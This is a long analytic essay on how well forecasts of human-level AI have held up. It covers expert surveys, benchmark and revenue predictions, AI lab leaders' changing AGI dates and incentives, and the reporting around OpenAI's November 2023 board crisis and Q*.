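Recent surveys don't fit the idea of a permanently receding date well. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) points out that the AI Impacts date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. If researchers had always put HLMI 45 years ahead, the 2024 date would have been 2069 instead of 2042. Eighteen years is within the traditional range, but the forecast reached it by getting closer.

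The LEAP medians of 2050 and 2047 were 24 and 21 years away when panelists gave their forecasts in 2026, so they also fit the old range. But a single forecast can't show whether the date is receding. If the same panel's median in 2028 is 2052, again 24 years away, the suspicion that it is receding will look much stronger.

Other forecasts now give dates much too soon to fit the pattern of earlier ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. The Metaculus date for general AI is four years away. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 66% of the researchers said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

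That poll also illustrates a problem Armstrong and Sotala raised. They distinguish "grind", steady work whose length people can often estimate, from "insight", a discovery nobody has made yet. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will solve a famous problem, because they know insight is unpredictable. According to Playtech, 52.4% of the respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery. Since 66% had given a date within five years or said AGI already existed, at least 18% must have held both views. Those in this group who expected AGI soon were predicting the date of an insight.

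### Milestones from the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys include forecasts for 32 narrower milestones. Scott Alexander's June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what had happened. Alexander later made forecasts himself as a co-author of *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Yes, 2019 |
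| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | Yes, 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Yes, 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Yes, 2023 |
| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | No |

The 2016 forecasts look impressive by Alexander's count, but that count depends on subjective grading. He found that six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later, and that only *Angry Birds* fell outside the respondents' 90% range. However, he marked transcribing speech in many accents and building a 3D model from a video as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but not in his table for the 2022 survey. If he had used the stricter grading for both, only four milestones from the 2016 survey would count as early.

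The 2022 forecasts did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and none came late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some milestones had already been reached before the survey. Researchers expected AI to master poker in 2027, though a program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019. Respondents might have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something already done, but this can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached less than four months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those five were four to ten years away. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, concluded that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

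Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, regardless of when they are asked. Someone who thinks writing an essay sounds moderately hard might say "six or seven years" in 2016 and be exactly right, then say something similar in 2022 and be badly wrong. He found that the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years if people had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. On this evidence, the idea of a receding date fits forecasts for small tasks better than forecasts for HLMI, which hardly moved over those years.

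In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066. By 2022 it had moved to 2037, and even that may be about a decade too late, because OpenAI claimed in October 2026 to have solved hundreds of open problems. Folding laundry, by contrast, will come at least five years later than the 2016 forecast if Ege Erdil is right to expect it in 2027.

The more recent surveys are harder to grade. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and fine-tune a language model without help. METR's time horizons suggest that current models could probably do both. If so, both milestones came early, but the horizons don't measure performance on those particular tasks.

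The 2024 survey may contain the largest error. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes solution would qualify, but as of 24 October 2026 nobody had formally validated it, and Todd thought validation could take several years.

If the proof holds, the event came about 28 years before the median date. Suppose a respondent had thought the chance was the same every year, with a 50% chance by the middle of 2054. The probability of a solution within the first 21 months would have been:

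1 − 0.5^(1.75/29.5) ≈ 4%

A result that unlikely is strong evidence that the forecast was poor, though a few such surprises are normal in a survey with dozens of questions. If the proof fails, the forecast's grade depends on whether any other problem OpenAI says it has solved is comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem, and mathematicians could dispute that for years.

Few people did better on this question. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt did predict one in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

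### Benchmarks and revenue

Different groups predicted AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes it a useful test of forecasting. LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, is useful for the same reason. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts about AI in 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results with the Digest and the AI Futures Project. LEAP panelists, including Todd, made most of the other forecasts below.

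| Measure and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
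| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most panelists', yet AI passed it a year early. The AI Digest group's forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right. The group was unusual in that half its members expected HLMI by 2030, and most members with AI experience had five years or less. They had seen OpenAI's o3 model reach 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%, and expected rapid progress to continue.

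In early 2025 Todd was unsure whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also says he was wrong to expect scores to rise by a fixed number of points. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and at the same pace a score of 10% would rise to 20%, not 12%. Forecasts that assume fixed yearly gains will therefore underestimate progress while scores are still low. Progress on open problems also surprised Todd, because he had expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and having original ideas.

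LEAP's forecasts for the 80% time horizon became outdated almost immediately. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that on 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's end-of-year forecast of 3 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will go from 3.1 to 3.5 hours in about three weeks. Todd forecast 6 hours for December and thinks this is on track.

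On the other benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, forecasters erred in both directions. They underestimated AI performance on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual), but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. Their forecast for machine-learning research problems was almost exactly right.

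The revenue forecast missed by more than any of these. Part of the problem was the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

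Todd concludes from results like these that almost everybody underestimated recent progress. He has an interest in that conclusion because he published an article in March 2025 arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which of his forecasts to discuss and scored them himself. However, he reports his failures, and both of his formal forecasts that missed his stated range were too slow. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

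### *AI 2027* and the company heads

*AI 2027* has been more accurate so far than most of these forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the story, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project, which published it. At that pace, an event the story places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between July 2027 and February 2028. Its revenue forecast was too low, putting the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

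This is a good score, but for the easier part of the story. Until late 2026, the story mostly describes better coding agents and growing investment, which a forecaster could predict by extending existing trends. Its distinctive claim is that AI then takes over AI research and progress becomes far faster. Progress at a steady 80% of the predicted pace in the first part doesn't show whether that will happen.

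Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to their story *AI 2027* that November, explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have well under a 50% chance. If 2027 passes without AGI, the story will have been wrong, but this alone won't show that their probabilities were bad.

The heads of AI companies have mostly been wrong about near-term dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades three of their predictions as missed: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's about AI agents at work. The site's list is a poor basis for a success rate because the site is unsigned, it chose what it calls the loudest predictions, and only five had been settled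 by September 2026.

The grades in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) depend on how someone turns a remark into a test. According to the scorecard, Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Some companies used agents that year, but the larger effect on output didn't appear. That doesn't strictly make the forecast false, because Altman said only that these things may happen.

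The ledger's other missed prediction has a similar problem. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows his career advice was bad, but hospitals can keep hiring radiologists even if a program reads some scans better than they do. The one settled success is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

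Todd judges the company heads less harshly. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers should have assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. This is compatible with the ledger, because a claim can miss its deadline and come true a year later. But a threefold delay matters more over longer periods. If "two years" stretches in the same way, it means two to six years. The record of short-term product claims is also weak evidence that predictions of AGI will be off by the same factor.

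### Whether AGI forecasts are too late as well

Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may need to move their AGI dates only slightly. In the LEAP forecasts, the experts' median dates were 2030 for eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will probably pass eight hours around the end of 2026, more than three years early. Moving the whole forecast three years earlier would put AGI at about 2047. An early result on the software tasks wouldn't show that the twenty-year gap is itself too long.

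The AI Digest survey gives more direct evidence. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than people who expected it later. The later group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave no reason to trust one group's HLMI dates over the other's.

Part of the reason is that people who expect similar benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Erdil's dates are later largely because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI, so he can expect high scores without expecting it soon.

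AI's effects outside the laboratory have been closer to what cautious forecasters expected. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, as he and most other forecasters predicted. AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. So forecasters have not underestimated everything about AI.

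AI revenue, a rough measure of use, complicates this picture because it grew faster than almost anyone expected. But $100 billion a year is still small compared with the whole economy, so revenue can beat every forecast without much effect on national output. If revenue keeps multiplying, it will soon have a noticeable effect on output, and forecasts of small economic effects will be tested much harder than they have been so far.

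Correcting an AGI date is also difficult because researchers predicted the order of milestones poorly. In the 2022 survey, the order in which they expected AI to master tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. They expected AI to master *Angry Birds* first, but it still hadn't by June 2023. A definition like HLMI requires success at every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. Forecasters who can't tell which tasks are hardest could predict dates that are too late for most tasks but too early for HLMI.

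## Predictions by the heads of AI laboratories

The heads of AI laboratories have used models that nobody outside their companies has seen. They also need investment, staff and government cooperation, which are easier to get if AGI seems close. Their short-term predictions have often come true late or not at all, but their private knowledge could still make their AGI predictions more informative than an outsider's.

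### Hassabis's changing dates

Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until August 2026. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five "earlier this year", according to a reprint in Mint, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. News outlets disagree about his earlier estimates. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) says he answered five to ten years in December 2025, while the Free Press Journal (2026) says the exact sequence is disputed.

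| Date of statement | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance within five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years away | 2031–2036 |
| About April 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 |
| About June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years away | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

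The middle of his range has moved about four years since January, from mid-2033 to spring 2029, but his date has moved only about a year since May. The magazine's "three to five years" matches his answers from April to June but not the one from January.

Only some of the answers came with a probability. Hassabis's June 2025 forecast, reported in Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, left about a 50% chance that AGI would arrive later or never. "Two to three years" could be his median estimate or a date by which he is nearly certain AGI will arrive. In early 2026, according to the website techyes, he also told Bloomberg that there was a 50% chance by 2030, which is at the early end of the range he gave at about the same time, in January.

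By his own account, Hassabis hardly changed his mind until recently. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as saying that DeepMind was "pretty much on track" with a 2010 prediction that AGI would take 20 years. The October forecast is the first in the table whose whole range falls before 2030.

His definition may have changed too. In January he said an AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to devise a theory like general relativity or invent a new genre of art. He added "physical intelligence", the bodily control that athletes have. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes this answer in full and contrasts it with the earlier arrival date Hassabis gave at Stanford University a few months later. Marcus accepts the January definition and, for the reasons Hassabis gave then,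 thinks AGI won't arrive this decade.

The October profile mentions the full cognitive range of the brain but not the body. If Hassabis no longer requires physical skill, part of the change in his predicted date comes from an easier target. Outlets also describe his proposed test differently. In the Free Press Journal's version, an AI with only the knowledge of 1911 must derive general relativity. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), an AI with the knowledge of 1901 must reach Einstein's 1905 discoveries.

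In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis attributed his growing confidence to the progress of AI agents and to his view that the industry had found the right technical path. These are good reasons to expect more useful AI soon, but they are weaker evidence for AGI by his January standard, which requires a system to come up with important new mathematical conjectures, not just solve existing ones.

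### Legg, Amodei and OpenAI

Shane Legg, DeepMind's other remaining co-founder, has kept the same forecast for almost fifteen years. He first published it, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, on his blog in late 2011, according to IT之家's 2023 Chinese report *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

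Legg now applies the forecast to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI, which could also develop scientific theories and compose symphonies, three to six years later. He would count a system as minimal AGI if it passed all the typical human tasks and teams of people with full access to it then found no weakness after months of searching.

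If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. That fits what Hassabis said in January, but even 2031 is more than a year after the end of the range he gave in October. Both men can see DeepMind's unreleased work, so seeing it doesn't lead insiders to a single date.

Keeping the same date for so long is itself a change of view. Suppose that in late 2011 Legg had spread his 50% evenly over the 17 years to the end of 2028. By September 2026, with no AGI, about 43 points of that probability would have expired and fewer than 7 would remain. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 would then be:

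6.6% / (100% − 43.4%) ≈ 12%

He probably gave the later years more weight, which would make the drop smaller. Even so, to stay at 50% he must have seen encouraging evidence or accepted an easier standard. He based the date on public trends in computing power and data, which he had read about in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

Amodei's dates have also moved little, although he describes what he is predicting in different ways. The Free Press Journal quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means 2027 or early 2028. His January 2026 forecast of Nobel-level performance within one to two years covers the same period. Sarma and colleagues report that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. People will be able to check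 these forecasts soon, provided they can agree on what counts as "almost all tasks".

In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This is a narrower event than the arrival of AGI, because an AI could do it and still be unable to do many other jobs.

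OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, which a company may set early to motivate its staff. It too concerns research rather than all intellectual work. Altman's recent public remarks don't give a date for AGI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The article describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution.

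In late 2025 Altman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was poorly defined, and that he wished everyone could agree that the industry had already passed it and was moving towards superintelligence. Once a company declares AGI achieved under its own definition, its forecast can no longer be proved wrong. When Kantrowitz repeated Altman's remarks to Hassabis, Hassabis replied that AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term". Legg also thinks it is too early to say that AGI exists, despite claims by executives at OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia.

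Other insiders expect slower progress. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. According to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg himself said in 2024 that practical use of AGI was "decades away" because costs would first have to fall and robotics would have to mature.

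### What insiders know

Laboratory heads see new models before outsiders do. In late July 2026, OpenAI briefed officials in Washington on Astra, which the company said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Outsiders saw Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores about five weeks later. Seeing a model weeks or months early can matter a great deal for a forecast about 2027, especially if AI is speeding up research, but much less for one about 2035.

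Internal measurements may be more valuable than early access to models. Sarma and colleagues say the best evidence of how much AI contributes to AI research consists of company productivity figures, records of code changes and analyses of how research projects proceed. Companies publish little of this, and what they publish often comes from researchers with reasons to emphasise AI's contribution, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a striking figure is typical.

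Insiders have sometimes been right when outsiders had doubts. In 2025 many people asked whether AI progress was slowing. Hassabis says in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), "For us internally, we were never questioning that." Later models supported his view. But he said this after the doubts had faded, and a chief executive would probably have defended his company's progress either way.

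Around April 2026, Hassabis said that AI was "a bit overhyped" in the short run, that scaling brought slightly smaller gains than it once had, and that AGI still needed advances in continual learning, memory, planning and consistency. These comments probably reflect what he believes, since they don't help Google sell its models. They also make his October forecast harder to assess, because the profile doesn't report which of these problems he now considers nearly solved.

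### What they stand to gain

Investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in 2026 and is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its leaders predicted very rapid progress. None of this shows that these leaders exaggerate, since people who sincerely expect AGI would also start companies and raise money.

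Predicting an early date also helps laboratories recruit. Leading companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom want to work where AGI will be built. ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reports that two of Google's best-known researchers left in June, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic. A laboratory head who publicly doubted that AGI was near would give such researchers a reason to consider joining a rival.

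The companies also attract people who already believe in AGI. Legg recalled that for a long time people wouldn't work on AGI safety because they didn't think AGI would happen. Those who joined the field early were therefore unusually confident, and some now run the field. Hassabis says he has worked towards AGI his "whole life", and Altman said he had waited his "whole life" for the singularity. If a company mostly hires believers, agreement among its staff is weak evidence, because they would probably have agreed before seeing any of its internal data.

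Forecasts can also influence regulation. In May 2026 Hassabis ended Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that his team had debated the line beforehand and that he wanted to be "authentic". But he told Axios that he had chosen some of his terms partly because they were "a little bit provocative" and he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently.

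That remark was about his vocabulary. He didn't say he had given an earlier date than he believed, but the remark does show that he chooses public statements partly for their effect. His use of the word "singularity" is a particularly poor guide to his views. In early 2026, according to techyes, he used it to mean the arrival of full AGI and said "we're nowhere near that". By May he was using it for the present era.

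Two months later, Hassabis proposed a US standards body for the most advanced AI, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. An early AGI date strengthens the case for acting quickly. The proposal would give companies like Google a large role, but it would also expose their models to outside tests, so wanting to influence regulation doesn't necessarily mean wanting to avoid it.

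Predictions can help make themselves true. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Chip companies adopted it as a schedule because any company that fell behind would lose customers. Optimistic AGI dates can likewise attract the money and people needed to meet them. A biased forecast could therefore become more accurate because investors believed it, but their belief would not solve a research problem that is harder than they think.

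### Investment as a forecast

A company's spending seems more trustworthy than its statements because it loses the money if its forecast is wrong. The largest AI project of the 1980s boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Large technology firms now spend more than 600 times that total on AI infrastructure every year.

But a firm doesn't have to expect AGI soon to spend this much. Suppose it would lose L if a rival built AGI first, and could prevent the loss by spending C. If p is the chance that the rival will otherwise succeed, the spending is worthwhile when:

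p × L > C

If C is $100 billion and L is $2 trillion, any probability above 5% is enough. An outsider can conclude from the $100 billion that the firm takes AGI seriously, but not that it thinks AGI is likely. Even the first conclusion may be too strong, because data centres can also earn money by running today's models for customers. Sarma and colleagues add that the biggest technology companies have few other attractive uses for so much capital.

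Spending on AI does not independently confirm what laboratory heads say, since the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts. Investments in start-ups can reflect the same opinions. For example, Google is helping to fund Discovery Loop, which its former chief scientist Jeff Dean founded to automate machine-learning research, and Alphabet took part in Isomorphic's latest funding round. Investments by outsiders are better evidence if the investors have examined the technology themselves, but many rely on what the founders tell them.

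### What outsiders infer from behaviour

Outsiders who can't see the models or the data look for clues in what insiders do. But one event can easily support opposite conclusions, as with Google's changes in August 2026. Hassabis gave up the daily management of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and told staff that AGI felt "close at hand". Axios called the changes the clearest institutional evidence yet that AI's leaders saw something extraordinary approaching.

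A Reuters report in Business Standard, *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*, gave a more ordinary explanation. Google had missed its planned June release of a flagship model, investors worried that it was falling behind, and senior staff were leaving. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) also described a restructuring after delays and departures. Alphabet didn't explain what had led to the changes or why they happened together. Its shares fell 4% that day.

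Hassabis may sincerely think AGI is near, and Google may also have wanted a different manager. Behaviour is good evidence of a belief only if it would be much less likely without that belief. Dean's departure to automate research is consistent with believing that such automation is close, but if he expected Google to build AGI soon, he had a strong reason to stay.

A pause in training is similarly ambiguous. A company might stop because a model has become alarmingly capable, or because its security has failed. Outsiders need to know what the company measured before it stopped to tell the difference. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share such data with regulators or a trusted group of evaluators, and METR's investigation at Anthropic shows that this is possible.

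After OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 without fully explaining why, many outsiders wondered whether the directors had seen an unannounced breakthrough.

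## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

One of the OpenAI board's jobs was to decide when the company had built AGI, so Altman's unexplained dismissal could look like news about AGI. Five days later, Reuters reported a secret discovery that seemed to explain the dismissal.

### A board with the power to declare AGI

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled both. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer for start-ups, told VentureBeat that the directors owed their duty to the mission of safe and beneficial AGI, and so to humanity rather than to investors. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) pointed out that the independent directors held no shares in the company.

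Six people sat on the board until 17 November. Three worked for OpenAI: the president and chairman Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Altman. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on security and technology policy at Georgetown University.

Days before the dismissal, VentureBeat reported that the board's six members would decide when OpenAI had "attained AGI". Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had a licence only to pre-AGI technology, so by declaring AGI the board could have denied it OpenAI's most valuable technology. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to giving a board this decision, but he thought it unusual and could imagine a "big dispute" with Microsoft.

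People who knew about this arrangement had reason to wonder whether the directors had seen something close to AGI. They could also suspect that Altman had hidden a result, because a board can't judge whether a system is AGI unless managers tell it what the system can do. VentureBeat had linked the three outside directors to effective altruism, a movement strongly concerned with the dangers of AI. OpenAI replied that none of its directors was an effective altruist.

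The Microsoft clause now looks like a weaker reason for suspicion than it did then. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. If those terms already applied in November 2023, a model that solved school mathematics could hardly have ended Microsoft's licence.

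The two companies later took the decision about AGI away from the board. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies. Microsoft said the new agreement offered greater predictability. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and can replace its directors at any time.

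### From 17 to 22 November

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any of the others without warning. The board had six members, so a majority was four, and if Altman and Brockman were opposed, all four of the other directors had to agree. Three more directors had left earlier in 2023, and if they had stayed, a majority would have required five votes.

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in San Francisco, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but asked him to stay on as president. Brockman resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported. Senior researchers Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry also resigned.

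On Saturday, OpenAI's management told staff in a memo that the board had fired Altman over a "breakdown in communication" and not "malfeasance", according to The Information. Investors pressed for his return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but they missed the deadline for a deal.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The directors told staff that night that they stood by their decision, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out*. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

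On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, though he didn't explain why he had voted for them.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Reuters published its story about Q* on Wednesday 22 November, with the dismissal still unexplained.

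### What Reuters reported

Two anonymous sources told Reuters that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a powerful AI discovery that they said could threaten humanity. According to the story's final version, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), the reporters had not seen the letter, and its writers did not answer their questions. The sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, including worries about selling new technology before understanding the consequences.

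Reuters attributed its description of Q* to only one of the two sources, who said that the new model could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. The problems were only at grade-school level, but the results had made researchers very optimistic about what Q* would do later. Reuters couldn't verify any of this.

OpenAI had reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school word problems, so school mathematics alone can't explain the researchers' excitement. If Q* was important, it was probably because of how it reached its answers, or because it could improve with more computing power.

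The connection between the letter and Q* is also loose. The final version describes a letter about a discovery and a project called Q*, but never directly states that the letter named Q*. It adds that researchers had "also flagged" an "AI scientist" team, which was trying to improve existing models' reasoning so they could eventually do scientific work. The letter may therefore have concerned research broader than Q*.

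Reuters changed the story several times after publication, and news sites that republished it at different times still show at least three versions.

| Subject | First version | Second version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the letter and the algorithm | "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" | "a key development ahead of the board's ouster" | "key developments before the board's ouster" |
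| Murati's message to staff | A letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions" | She mentioned Q* and said that researchers had sent the board a letter | OpenAI acknowledged Q* and a letter |
| OpenAI's response | No comment | Murati had described the coming media reports without commenting on their accuracy | Murati had alerted staff to media stories without commenting on their accuracy |
| Altman's hint at a summit on 16 November | Not mentioned | He believed AGI was in sight | He believed major advances were in sight |

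In the first version, Reuters called the letter and the algorithm a catalyst for the dismissal. Its only direct statement that the letter was about Q* came from one source's account of Murati's message. In the second version, Reuters removed both that statement and the word "catalyst". All three versions list the letter among the grievances that led to the dismissal, but only on the word of the two anonymous sources.

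Murati's message to staff may not even confirm that the letter existed. She wrote it after Reuters had contacted OpenAI, so she knew at least roughly what the reporters were going to publish. The company's spokesperson said she was only warning staff about the story. If so, a source who heard her mention a letter was hearing Reuters' own information repeated. The message would be good evidence that the letter existed if she was speaking from her own knowledge, but outsiders can't tell whether she was without the full text.

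Some other reporters made the connection sound firmer than Reuters had. The next morning, Hetzner (2023) wrote in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that directors had learned of Q*'s success at school mathematics from the letter. He also wrote, apparently by mistake, that the board had sent the letter.

### The Verge's denial

The Verge, a technology news site, contradicted Reuters's report the same week. According to 9to5Mac, The Verge's source, a person familiar with the matter, said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

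*About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*, a blog post from that week, notes that The Verge had one source for its denial and Reuters had two for its story. The difference doesn't settle much, because all three were anonymous. Reuters' two sources could have heard about the letter from the same colleague, and The Verge's source could have been protecting the company or a director. The post also notes that readers could accept either story without believing that OpenAI had made a breakthrough towards AGI.

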